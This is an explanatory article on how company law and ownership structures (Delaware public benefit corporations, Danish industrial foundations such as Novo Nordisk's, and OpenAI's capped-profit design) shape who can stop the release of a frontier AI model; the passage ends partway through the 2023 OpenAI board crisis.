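# Purpose-bound corporate governance and board oversight of frontier AI releases

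## How company law binds directors to a purpose

Purpose-bound corporate governance refers to legal arrangements that commit a company to a stated public aim and give someone other than its ordinary investors the power to enforce it. In parts of Europe, especially in Denmark, nonprofit foundations own and run businesses on such terms. The best-known American examples are OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) traces both companies' unusual structures to the worry that developers focused only on profit will make unsafe choices when those bring in more money.

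That worry is greatest when a company decides whether to release a model, that is, to make it available outside the company. Release brings revenue, and a company cannot easily undo the harm a dangerous model does once outsiders are using it. Whether anyone inside the company can stop or delay a release, and whether anyone can hold that person to account, depends first on company law. The rules on directors' duties come from the state where a company is incorporated, wherever its offices are. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that state is Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate.

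### The board and its duties

Stockholders own a corporation but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which manages the business or directs the people who do. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the board's tasks in a startup with venture-capital backing: it hires and fires senior managers, approves pay, stock options and budgets, and advises on long-term strategy, including a sale of the company. Investors usually take board seats as a condition of investing. The paper does not list product launches among the board's tasks, and managers ordinarily decide on them. A board may make the decision itself, since its authority covers the whole business, but general company law does not require it to.

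Directors owe the company and its stockholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to gather all the important information they reasonably can before making a decision. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the company's interests ahead of their own. It also includes a duty to oversee the company's central risks.

A director can fall short of these duties and still win in court, because Delaware judges separate what directors ought to do from how closely a judge reviews what they did. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, sets out the levels of review. Under the default, the business judgment rule, a judge does not second-guess a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake and acted in good faith. A stockholder who complains of carelessness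 under this rule must show gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness. Judges look more closely in a few recurring situations. When a board sells control of the company, for instance, they apply "enhanced scrutiny" and examine whether the directors acted reasonably.

Money damages are even harder to win. Delaware lets a company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) free directors from personal liability for careless decisions. Where a charter does this, most claims for damages against directors require proof of disloyalty or bad faith.

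### Craigslist and the ordinary company

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors' duties of care and loyalty require them to serve the stockholders' financial interest. They may spend money on employees, customers or the public, but only as a means to that end. Cook repeats the usual formula, that directors must seek "to promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders". The formula goes back to *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 case about the classified-advertising site craigslist.

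Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled craigslist and did not want to run it for maximum profit. eBay had bought 28.4% of the stock in 2004. To keep eBay from gaining influence, the two men adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which dilutes a stockholder who acquires more shares than the board wants. They also issued new stock and staggered the directors' terms so that eBay could not elect a director on its own. According to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the court cancelled the rights plan and the stock issue as breaches of fiduciary duty to eBay but let the staggered board stand. Jennifer Voss (2010), in *The eBay Decision*, called the ruling the first in Delaware on whether a board may use a poison pill to protect a "corporate culture" apart from any gain to stockholders. The court decided that a board may not do so, at least on those facts.

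Newmark and Buckmaster held the rest of the stock, about 71.6%. They could elect a majority of the board and outvote eBay on almost anything. They still lost, because eBay had the right to sue as a minority stockholder and they had defended their purpose as a good in itself. A better-advised board would have argued that craigslist's culture made the site valuable. Gad Weiss reports in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that, because directors can make such arguments, some scholars regard the duty to maximize stockholder wealth as practically unenforceable except against directors who openly admit to pursuing something else.

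### What the Delaware statute changes

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company that issues stock, pays dividends and can list on an exchange. In August 2026, the law firm Weil counted nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that were publicly traded or planned to be soon. Eight short sections of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, 361 to 368, contain the rules specific to PBCs, and ordinary corporate law covers everything else.

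Section 362 requires a PBC to name in its charter one or more specific public benefits that it will promote. It defines a public benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, entities, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. This purpose is broad enough to cover nearly every safety measure a board could want to take, but its breadth also gives a judge little basis for assessing a particular decision.

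Section 365(a) then changes the object of the directors' duties. The board must manage the company in a manner that balances three things:

- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit in the charter.

Directors must balance all three, but the section does not rank them, weight them or set a minimum for any of them. A charter can rank them for particular questions, as OpenAI's does for safety and security.

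Section 365(b) limits how far the balance can be enforced in court. Directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company. Someone injured by an AI model may be able to sue the company under tort law, but cannot sue its directors for striking the balance badly. The rest of the subsection gives directors a safe harbor. When a decision involves the balance, they have met their duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The wording closely follows the business judgment rule.

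Under Section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in striking the balance. Without a conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the charter clause that shields directors from damages, unless the charter provides otherwise. In the version in Justia's *2018 Delaware Code* (2018), a company had to write this second protection into its charter. The legislature has since made it the default, so a founder who wants directors to face damages for neglecting the purpose must now write that into the charter.

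Section 366 requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board chooses the objectives and standards and makes the assessment. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outside body certify it unless its charter or bylaws require it to. Many AI models have a commercial life shorter than two years, so an AI company could comply without giving stockholders any safety test results before a release.

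Section 367 limits who can sue over the balance. Plaintiffs must together hold at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. In a company with stock on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The gap between the two thresholds grows with the company's value. In a private PBC worth $500 billion, plaintiffs need $10 billion of stock, which in practice restricts the right to founders, very large investors and perhaps a few early employees. If that company lists its shares at the same value, plaintiffs need only $2 million of stock, or 0.0004%, and many pension funds and wealthy individuals qualify.

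An ordinary corporation has no 2% minimum, so a holder of even one share can bring a derivative suit, which is a lawsuit in the company's name, usually against its directors. A casebook on the H2O platform draws the same contrast. The 2% rule applies to actions to enforce the balance, so as written it does not apply to a stockholder with a different complaint, such as self-dealing by a director.

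The eight sections require no special vote to give up PBC status, so the general rules on amending a charter apply. A board and a majority of the voting stock can normally remove the purpose, unless the founders have given someone else a veto.

### The first ruling

For thirteen years no Delaware judge ruled on what these duties require. Cook's opinion of July 29, 2026 is the first to do so, and it arose from a financing at MPower, a PBC that lends to international students in North America. In January 2025 MPower was about to fall below the $17 million in cash that its loans required it to keep. Two funds that held about a quarter of its stock and $109 million of its debt offered $20 million in new money. In return, they could convert their old debt into stock at a little over $2 a share, against $15.50 in the last funding round, and would end up with nearly 85% of the company. A committee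 of three independent directors hired its own lawyers and bankers, looked for other offers and approved the deal. Holders of more than half the stock had objected in writing and asked for a vote, but no vote took place.

Stockholders with nearly 30% of the shares sued. In an ordinary company they would have relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware case that requires directors who sell control to seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because a duty to maximize price contradicts a duty to balance. He left open whether judges should still apply enhanced scrutiny to how PBC directors sell control, and decided the case under the safe harbor. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they could not show gross negligence. The last condition rules out a decision that no sensible person would approve. Cook equated such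 a decision with corporate waste, in which the company gets literally nothing for what it gives. MPower got the cash it needed, so the sale was not waste, and he dismissed the case.

No Delaware court has yet ruled on the merits of a claim that directors failed to balance. The plaintiffs' complaint was about price, and they didn't argue that the committee had done no balancing until a later brief, which was too late. They also offered no facts to support the argument. Cook criticized them for not having used section 220, the Delaware provision that lets stockholders demand to inspect a company's books and records. He thought it conceivable that a plaintiff could show bad faith by alleging that directors had made no attempt at all to balance, but he noted that section 365(c) may rule out damages on that basis when the directors have no conflict.

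Four weeks after Cook's ruling, Apostolos Latsonas wrote in *The Punctilio of Humanity* (2026) that Delaware courts have not defined what the balance requires. He did not mention the case, but he is still right about the content of the balance. Cook's opinion settles that PBC directors serve a different end from other directors, but it contains almost nothing on how much weight they must give a public benefit.

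### Why the balance permits more than it compels

An imaginary PBC has a charter that commits it to developing AI safely. Its staff report that a finished model substantially helps people break into computer networks, and that three more months of work would probably fix the problem. Waiting will cost $1 billion in sales.

The safe harbor protects directors based on how they decide, so it can cover either a delay or a release. If the board waits and a large stockholder sues over the lost billion, the suit fails once the directors show that they read the report, had no private interest in the outcome and gave a reason that a sensible person could accept. The board might instead release the model on schedule because the revenue will pay for next year's safety research and a competitor is about to offer something similar. If another stockholder then sues for neglect of the public benefit, the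 same showing defeats that suit.

The statute's safe harbor would not protect a board that released the model without asking for the report, or a director who stood to profit personally from the launch date. A board might also lose protection for a release that no reasonable person could defend, but if waste is the test, a release that earns money will hardly ever qualify, however dangerous the model. Cook was ruling on a loan, though, and no case rules out a less narrow reading of the same words by a judge faced with a serious threat to the public. The safe harbor also helps investors who press for an early release. Cook concluded that because it treats the directors as having met their duties, nobody can be liable for helping them breach those duties.

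The PBC form does give directors this permission, but Weiss doubts that AI companies needed it, because directors of an ordinary startup can already justify spending on safety by arguing that unsafe products bring lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. The business judgment rule protects them if they turn out to be wrong. Venture investors are also unlikely to sue, since a reputation for taking founders to court would lose them future deals.

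Weiss is persuasive about most everyday decisions, but less so about two others. The first is whether to adopt a safety measure that will plainly lose stockholders money in both the short and long run. Directors of an ordinary company would have to hide their reason or invent another, while PBC directors can record the true reason in the minutes. The second is a sale of the company. Leo Strine, a former head of Delaware's courts whom Cook cites at length, pointed out in 2014 that under *Revlon* an ordinary board may not consider which bidder would be the most responsible owner. A PBC board may consider this, and may reject a higher offer from a buyer it expects to be careless.

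### The dispute over enforcement

Critics of the public benefit corporation (PBC) focus on directors who do not want to pursue its public benefit. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that a company can use the public benefit as a pretext while it pursues profit, and that statements of purpose, fiduciary duties and disclosure will do little even to slow it down. They dismissed PBC status for OpenAI as a "fig leaf" in 2024, before the company's 2025 restructuring and the controls that came with it. Opponents of that restructuring called a PBC's duty to its public benefit "toothless in practice", and Weiss agrees that the form puts only very soft constraints on directors. Greg Curtis, who directs the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, itself a PBC, told Latsonas that the form can become greenwashing because boards have wide discretion and report on their own success.

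It is unclear whether public officials can enforce a PBC's purpose. Latsonas expects that Delaware's attorney general can intervene if a PBC abandons its purpose, a power that is well established for charities. However, the PBC sections give the attorney general no role, and section 367, read literally, bars anyone without the required shares from suing over how directors balance interests. Where a charity controls a PBC, charity law gives the attorney general a stronger basis for intervening.

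Defenders of the public benefit corporation (PBC) focus on directors who want to pursue its purpose. Amy Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, welcome Cook's ruling because it gives informed boards without conflicts of interest "significant protection and flexibility". They are corporate lawyers at a firm that advises companies on adopting the form, and such clients pay for certainty for their boards. Still, they read the statute correctly. A director who wants to delay the release of a dangerous model but fears an investor's lawsuit is safer in a PBC than in any other form of Delaware corporation.

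Both camps agree on what the statute does, but they differ over which kind of director will be on the board when the decision comes. The statute doesn't determine this, because it leaves the election of directors to whoever holds the votes. McDonnell and Rozenshtein therefore put more hope in structures that change who chooses the directors, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Weiss adds that contracts can achieve much of this without a PBC. Any Delaware company's charter can require a particular holder's consent for certain decisions, and since 2024 the law has expressly allowed boards to grant similar vetoes by agreement.

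### Four questions for every company

Readers can therefore learn little from a company's label about who could stop a release. Four other facts are more informative, though they can suggest different answers for the same company.

- **What duty do the directors owe?** In an ordinary company they serve the stockholders' financial interest, and in a PBC a balance of three interests. A charter can go further and put the purpose first on some subjects. The answer fixes the grounds on which a board may refuse a release, and whether it ever has to.

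- **Who appoints and removes them?** A director who delays a profitable model may be acting lawfully and still lose the seat at the next election. If investors elect the board, the freedom to balance lasts as long as their patience. Where a foundation or trust does, much depends on how its own members get their places and on whether they would use their power against a successful chief executive.

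- **Who can sue?** In a PBC the thresholds in section 367 decide whether anyone outside a small circle can complain about the balance, and a stock-market listing widens that circle enormously. People whom a model may harm are not in it. For a nonprofit parent, the attorney general matters more than any stockholder.

- **What information reaches them?** Directors who never see a safety test cannot act on it, and Weiss warns that independent outsiders know less than the founders they supervise. Fan and Nguyen would have the law require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. Would-be plaintiffs have the same difficulty, as the MPower stockholders found. After that case the law firm Akerman advised PBC boards to record in their minutes how they weighed each interest. Such records help directors to defend themselves, and they are also what a stockholder with a right to inspect the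 books would ask for first.

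## Foundation-owned companies and the Novo Nordisk board change of 2025

Steward-ownership removes a public benefit corporation's dependence on its investors' patience by giving the votes to people other than the investors. The practice is more than a century old, though the name is recent. *Steward Ownership* (Sanders and Neitzel, 2025) defines it by two principles. First, control belongs to "stewards", who are committed to the company and choose successors who share its values. Nobody can buy or inherit the position. Second, profit serves the company's purpose, so stewards may earn a normal salary but receive no share of the profits, even if the company closes and sells its assets. Outside investors can still earn a return, normally through non-voting shares.

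Lawyers call the ban on paying profits to stewards an asset lock, although the company remains free to buy and sell assets. A steward-owned company's purpose doesn't have to be charitable, and can simply be to keep a founder's engineering business going. Sanders and Neitzel, who helped write a German draft law for such companies, use a definition that is stricter than some existing practice. In the Netherlands, for example, some companies that count as steward-owned let people with a right to profits keep a minority of the votes. According to Triodos Bank's *Characteristics of steward-ownership*, no EU country has a legal form designed for steward-ownership, so founders adapt foundations, trusts and classes of shares.

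### Four ways to hold the votes

The best-known steward-owned companies belong to industrial foundations. A founder irrevocably gives a controlling stake in the company to a nonprofit foundation, which has no owners of its own. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewer this way since 1882. A foundation's board follows the founder's charter, which usually requires it to preserve and develop the company and to give surplus money to causes such as research or art. The company's own board runs the business, but according to *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018), the foundation's board appoints the company's directors, ratifies major decisions on mergers and capital, and typically expects to approve the overall strategy and the choice of chief executive.

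Such a foundation usually depends on the dividends of a single company. If the company gives up a profitable product, the foundation has less money to give away.

The German manufacturer Bosch avoids this conflict by giving the votes and the profits to different bodies. Sanders's diagram of the structure shows profits going to the charitable Robert Bosch Stiftung, which has no votes, and the votes belonging to a partnership called Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, which receives no profits. The people who vote therefore have no dividends to lose when they turn down a profitable plan. Robert Bosch, who died in 1942, described three possible structures in his will, and according to stewards.gr his executors chose this one with the company's long-term future in mind. Thomsen suspects that tax played a part, because the state of Baden-Württemberg exempts a charitable foundation from tax only if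 it stays out of managing its company.

American founders have rarely used industrial foundations since 1969, when Congress limited a private foundation and people connected with it to 20% of a company's voting stock. A foundation that exceeds the limit pays a tax of 10% of the value of the excess, and a further 200% if it still doesn't sell the excess. Yvon Chouinard, the founder of Patagonia, used a trust instead. He transferred all the company's shares to a trust and a nonprofit (Cools and Bueken, 2025). Since the transfer in 2022, a perpetual purpose trust has held the votes, and the nonprofit, the Holdfast Collective, has received the profits to spend on fighting climate change. A purpose trust has no named beneficiaries who could take a negligent trustee to court. In Oregon's version, the stewardship trust, a "trust enforcer" supervises the trustee in their place.

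Small companies often cannot afford a foundation of their own, but they can use a veto share, also known as a golden share. In the model Sanders (2025) describes, founders and employees hold 99% of the votes and receive no dividends. An outside foundation holds the remaining 1%, which carries a veto over any sale of the company or change to its structure. Impact Terms lists the German search engine Ecosia among the companies with such a share.

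In all four forms, the company's board and managers decide about products unless the founder adds other terms to the documents. The holder of a veto share can block a sale but cannot remove a director with 1% of the votes. A foundation or trust with most of the votes can replace directors whose decisions it dislikes, and that power would be its main influence over a dangerous product.

### What the research shows

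Most of the statistical evidence comes from Denmark. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that industrial foundations control a quarter of the country's 100 largest corporations. Standard economic theory predicts that these companies will do badly, because the foundation's directors usually choose their own successors, earn a fixed fee whatever the company's results and face no threat of a hostile takeover.

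*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares 394 foundation-owned Danish firms with about 50,000 others, using data from 2003 to 2012 and excluding financial firms. It estimates that a foundation-owned firm has a 30% chance of surviving past the age of 40, against 10% for the others. *Steward-ownership* (2021), a handbook for lawyers from the Purpose Foundation, which advocates this kind of ownership, claims that such companies are six times as likely as conventional ones to survive forty years, double the ratio in the Danish figures.

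The foundation-owned firms also took less financial risk. They financed 52% of their assets with equity rather than debt or other liabilities, compared with 42% at other firms. After controls for size, profitability and industry, the gap was 11 percentage points against all other firms and 6 points against family firms. Managers left foundation-owned firms less often, but after a year of losses, departures rose more sharply there than at family firms. Among large companies, the rise at foundation-owned firms was not unusually sharp.

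On profitability, Thomsen's review covers several countries and periods:

| Foundation-owned firms | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms among Denmark's 300 largest non-financial companies, 1982–92 | Investor-owned and family-owned companies | No significant difference in returns or sales growth; steadier earnings |
| 20 companies on the Copenhagen exchange, 1996–99 | The other companies in a sample of 171 | Similar stock returns after adjustment for risk, and similar accounting returns |
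| All Danish foundation-owned companies, 2000–12 | Other Danish companies | Lower return on assets overall, but higher among large firms; sales growth of 4.8% a year against 6.7% |
| 26 listed Swedish companies | Other listed companies | Better returns on new investment than firms with dispersed owners; no different from firms with other large owners |
| German companies | Companies of similar size in the same industry | Significantly lower return on equity; no significant difference in return on assets |

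Large foundation-owned companies earn about as much as their competitors and grow more slowly. Hansmann and Thomsen warn that even this comparison may overstate their performance. Foreign buyers often take over the most profitable ordinary Danish companies, which then leave the stock exchange and drop out of the comparison, while foundations can refuse to sell. A foundation that can't easily raise new capital may also approve only its company's best projects, which raises the average return even though the company passes up other profitable projects.

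The survival figures have a similar problem. Founders usually hand over a company to a foundation late in life, once it has succeeded, so businesses that fail young lower only the comparison group's survival rate. To allow for this, Thomsen and colleagues looked at companies that had reached the age of 30. By age 60, 80% of the ordinary companies had disappeared, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. Part of the remaining gap arises because the study counted companies absorbed by another firm as having disappeared, and foundations rarely agree to sell. Foundation-owned firms were no less likely to disappear than family firms of similar size and profitability.

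Another possibility is that founders who already plan for the long term are the ones who choose a foundation. Thomsen and colleagues accept that causation may partly run this way. Hansmann and Thomsen reply to a narrower objection, that the companies still benefit from their founders' success. Half of the firms in their sample had belonged to a foundation for more than fifty years, a long time for the founders' success to keep affecting results. The closest thing to a causal test is a study by Kuhn and Thomsen, summarized in the review, which compared Danish firms that changed to foundation ownership with similar firms that did not. It found no significant effect on performance.

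A company can evidently prosper without profit-seeking owners in control. It is much less certain that foundation ownership makes a company more careful. "Risk" in these studies means debt and unsteady earnings, and a company with no debt can still sell a dangerous product. Thomsen and colleagues note that foundation ownership requires a company to have a solid equity base and enough cash to fund much of its own growth. This makes it a poor match for frontier AI developers, which rely heavily on outside investors.

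### How the foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's board

Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) reports that it holds more than 25% of the company's shares and more than 70% of the votes through its investment company, Novo Holdings. Other investors own most of the capital but have less than 30% of the votes. Danish foundations have traditionally kept control this way, by holding A shares with many votes each while outside investors buy B shares with few. Novo Nordisk's B shares trade in Copenhagen.

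Wegovy made Novo Nordisk Europe's most valuable company in 2024. By October 2025 the company had fallen behind its American rival Eli Lilly, and its shares had lost over 40% that year, according to Parameter. The board had already replaced the chief executive with Mike Doustdar, and the company had announced a restructuring plan on September 10.

The board and the foundation then disagreed about how much to change the board. Novo Nordisk (2025) gave the board's account in its announcement of October 21. The directors had proposed adding selected new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted a more extensive change. Helge Lund, the chair, said the two had been unable to "reach a common understanding". Because the foundation controlled most of the votes, the board decided to call an extraordinary general meeting for shareholders to elect new directors.

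In a statement the same day, the foundation thanked the old board for its work through years of unprecedented growth and endorsed Doustdar and his plan. Its chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, said that Doustdar needed a board with new competencies and perspectives, and that the market was moving too fast to wait for the ordinary annual meeting in March. Parameter reports a blunter criticism, that the outgoing board had been too slow to recognize market changes and respond to Eli Lilly.

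Lund, vice chair Henrik Poulsen and five independent directors did not stand for re-election. Only four employee-elected directors and Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, stayed. Novo Nordisk reported that the meeting on November 14 elected Sørensen as chair and Cees de Jong as vice chair, along with new members including Britt Meelby Jensen and Stephan Engels. Mikael Dolsten, one of the foundation's candidates, dropped out before the vote, and Novo Nordisk announced that the foundation would not replace him for that meeting. The incoming board would look for two more candidates before March 2026.

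Investors seem to have disliked the news, though the evidence is thin. Devdiscourse's *Novo Nordisk Faces Boardroom Shakeup Amid Foundation's Bold Move* (2025) reported that the shares fell 3% the next day and described investors and analysts as unsettled. A one-day fall of that size may have other causes, and it is little evidence of whether the change was wise. Investors who objected could not outvote the foundation, though they could sell their shares.

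### Power without a test of restraint

A nonprofit owner replaced every independent director of one of Europe's largest companies within 24 days of the public announcement. The directors stood aside without a contested election because they knew the owner had the votes to win. The case is a counterexample to the claim that purpose-bound owners are too passive or distant to use their powers. The precedent matters for AI companies because the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also depend on the power to choose directors.

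The 2025 board change is a precedent for commercial intervention only. The foundation and the board both supported the new chief executive but disagreed over how many directors should go and how soon. Neither cited drug safety or neglect of the foundation's health mission as a reason for the change. BioSpace described the foundation as calling for more aggressive changes to revive the company's fortunes, which an impatient investor would also have wanted. A revival would bring the foundation more money for its charitable work. The episode therefore doesn't show whether the foundation would remove a board for selling a product too early if doing so would reduce the foundation's own income.

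The facts that prompted the change, Novo Nordisk's share price and its weakening position against Eli Lilly, were also public. A foundation's board normally receives regular briefings on its company's finances as well. A failed safety test of an unreleased AI model is not public, so an owner with no right to see the results might learn of the danger only after release.

Even a well-informed owner might act too late. Replacing a board in twenty-four days is fast, but it would not stop a launch planned for the following week. The power to replace directors would work then only if the directors expected to lose their seats and held the model back themselves. An owner that wants to be certain of stopping a release needs a separate power to halt it.

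### Who supervises the foundation

An industrial foundation has no shareholders who could vote out its board. In Denmark the main outside check is a government agency, the Foundation Authority. Thomsen describes its powers as wide on paper. It can demand any information from a foundation, appoint an outside auditor or lawyer to investigate, and replace the board. Foundations need its approval to change their charters or make extraordinary business decisions that could endanger their purpose.

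In practice the supervision is light. The agency checks whether a foundation obeys the law and its charter, but it cannot intervene in business decisions. It may remove directors only for gross violations, which do not include poor management. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of one recent removal, in a case where someone had set up a foundation to escape creditors. Private parties generally have no standing to sue foundation directors for mismanagement. The agency could have examined whether the Novo Nordisk Foundation had breached its charter by changing the company's board, but it had no authority to judge whether the new directors were a good choice.

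A charter's wording therefore matters a great deal. Hansmann and Thomsen quote the Hempel Foundation's charter as typical. The foundation must first secure the company's continuation and development "on a sound business and economic basis", and it supports charitable causes from what is left over. A regulator who enforces such a charter protects the company's commercial health. A founder who wanted the regulator to enforce caution would have to make safety a duty in the charter that comes before growth, in terms precise enough for an outsider to check.

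Distance between the foundation's board and the company's board is another safeguard, and at Novo Nordisk it has shrunk. Sørensen, the company's chief executive until 2016, has chaired the foundation since 2018 and kept that post when he became chair of the company. He gave up a third post, the chair of Novo Holdings, and was succeeded there by Lars Green, who also sits on the foundation's board. The foundation describes Sørensen's double role as temporary, for two to three years. The arrangement has the advantage that the head of the foundation now sees what the company's directors see, but the foundation must also judge the performance of a board that its own chair leads. In their study of 110 Danish firms, Hansmann and Thomsen found that companies performed better where the foundation's governance put its directors in the position of independent-minded owners, at some distance from the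 managers, though they could not establish why.

Other designs give outsiders a say in who sits on the controlling body. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation. The Purpose Foundation, a Swiss nonprofit that holds veto shares in companies worldwide, needs the consent of an Entrepreneurs' Council to elect board members or amend its articles. Those companies elect the council, so they help choose the people who are supposed to restrain them. This gives them some protection against an overbearing foundation, but may make it harder for the foundation to refuse them. The Carlsberg method avoids that problem. Thomsen reports that Danish foundations with outside appointments have performed no better financially than those whose boards choose their own members, and perhaps slightly worse. Nobody appears to have compared how faithfully the two groups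 follow their charters.

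## OpenAI's capped returns and the dismissal of its chief executive in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and they set up a company to raise the money. The new structure resembled a Danish industrial foundation, because a nonprofit controlled the company and the nonprofit's directors apparently chose their own successors. Unlike Danish foundations, OpenAI also limited how much each investor could earn.

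### A nonprofit in charge of a business

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). It was a limited partnership, in which investors put in money and a general partner runs the business. The nonprofit was the general partner, so its board controlled the company. The partnership employed about 100 people, most of OpenAI's staff.

The partnership's main duty was to advance the OpenAI Charter, which is a published statement of principles, not a corporate charter. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Their paperwork opened with warnings in large purple boxes.

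OpenAI later ran the business through a limited liability company, OpenAI Global. Weiss explains that the owners of such a company can easily change or remove its managers' fiduciary duties by agreement. OpenAI could therefore put its mission above profit, whereas a public benefit corporation balances the two by default. On paper, this gave OpenAI's board stronger grounds than most boards have for refusing a profitable release.

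OpenAI also had rules against conflicts of interest. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The announcement gave payouts to investors as an example, but the wording was broad enough to cover a dispute over a profitable model.

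In July 2019, while discussing OpenAI's new partnership with Microsoft, co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology and would refuse if a license ran against its mission.

The 2019 announcement contained no procedure for using this authority. It did not list the decisions managers had to bring to the board or the safety information directors would receive. This mattered little at the time, because OpenAI planned to concentrate on research and had no commercial products to release.

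### What the cap changed for an investor

OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. TechCrunch reported when OpenAI announced the plan that an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

Suppose the $10 million buys a right to 1% of everything the company eventually pays out, and later investors do not dilute this share. The investor receives 1% of the total or $1 billion, whichever is less.

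| Total the company pays out | Ordinary investor with 1% | Investor with a 100-fold cap | Excess for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million | $0 |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

Suppose that releasing a new model would add $2 billion to the company's value. As long as that value stays below $100 billion, the release is worth $20 million to both the capped investor and the ordinary one, so they have the same financial reason to press for it. The cap removes the capped investor's reason only after the company has paid out, or is certain to pay out, $100 billion.

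The cap does make extreme gambles less attractive to investors. Suppose the company can choose between a safe strategy that will produce $40 billion and a risky one with a 10% chance of producing $500 billion and otherwise nothing. An ordinary investor with a 1% share would get $400 million from the safe strategy and an average of $500 million from the risky one, and so may prefer to gamble. If the same investor's return were capped at $1 billion, the gamble would be worth only $100 million on average, a quarter of the return from the safe strategy.

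This aversion to gambles could make capped investors more cautious about racing recklessly to build the most powerful system. Weiss points out that it can also work against safety. Strict safety standards often cost money now for an uncertain reward later, and people with less to gain from the company's future growth are less likely to support them. Which effect is stronger depends on whether rushing a release or delaying it looks like the bigger financial risk to the company.

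Weiss also objects that a large technology company may invest in an AI developer to get early access to its models or to sell it cloud computing, and a cap on payouts limits neither benefit. This applies especially to Microsoft, which had the most leverage of OpenAI's investors and was the least influenced by the cap. Microsoft licensed OpenAI's technology, supplied its computing power and had reportedly committed more than $13 billion by 2024.

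OpenAI has not published a full list of its caps, and there is little public information about the later ones. OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected later caps to be lower than 100-fold, and it negotiated them with each investor. Weiss repeats a press rumor that Microsoft's first $1 billion carried a 20-fold cap, which would have limited its return to $20 billion. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the original 100-fold cap rise over time.

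If Altman's figure was right, the later caps had more effect on incentives than the 100-fold one. With an 8-fold cap, the investor in the table would stop gaining once the company had paid out $8 billion.

The best argument for the cap is that, without it, an owner could collect an enormous share of the world's income if advanced AI replaced a large part of human labor. OpenAI expected that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and employees. The cap reserved most of those gains for a nonprofit that had to use them for everyone's benefit. In the last row of the table, the nonprofit receives four-fifths of what an ordinary investor would have kept.

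Such sums seemed remote in 2019, but not for long. Ignoring dilution, someone who invested at a $3 billion valuation would reach a 100-fold return when the company was worth $300 billion. In May 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion. OpenAI had already exchanged the capped interests for ordinary stock in its 2025 restructuring.

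### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board had the power to stop a release, which the cap was never meant to do by itself. The board had shrunk from eight members in 2019 to six by November 2023. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Brockman, the president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

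The three outsiders needed one more vote for a majority, and Sutskever provided it. On Friday, November 17, the four of them dismissed Altman as chief executive, removed him from the board, and removed Brockman as chair. In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) said, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job.

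Fan and Nguyen report that Brockman, who had not been at the meeting, resigned the same day. He said the only manager who had known of the plan in advance was Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati, whom the board appointed interim chief executive. By Saturday, under pressure from investors and employees, the board reportedly wanted Altman and Brockman back. But on Sunday it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch.

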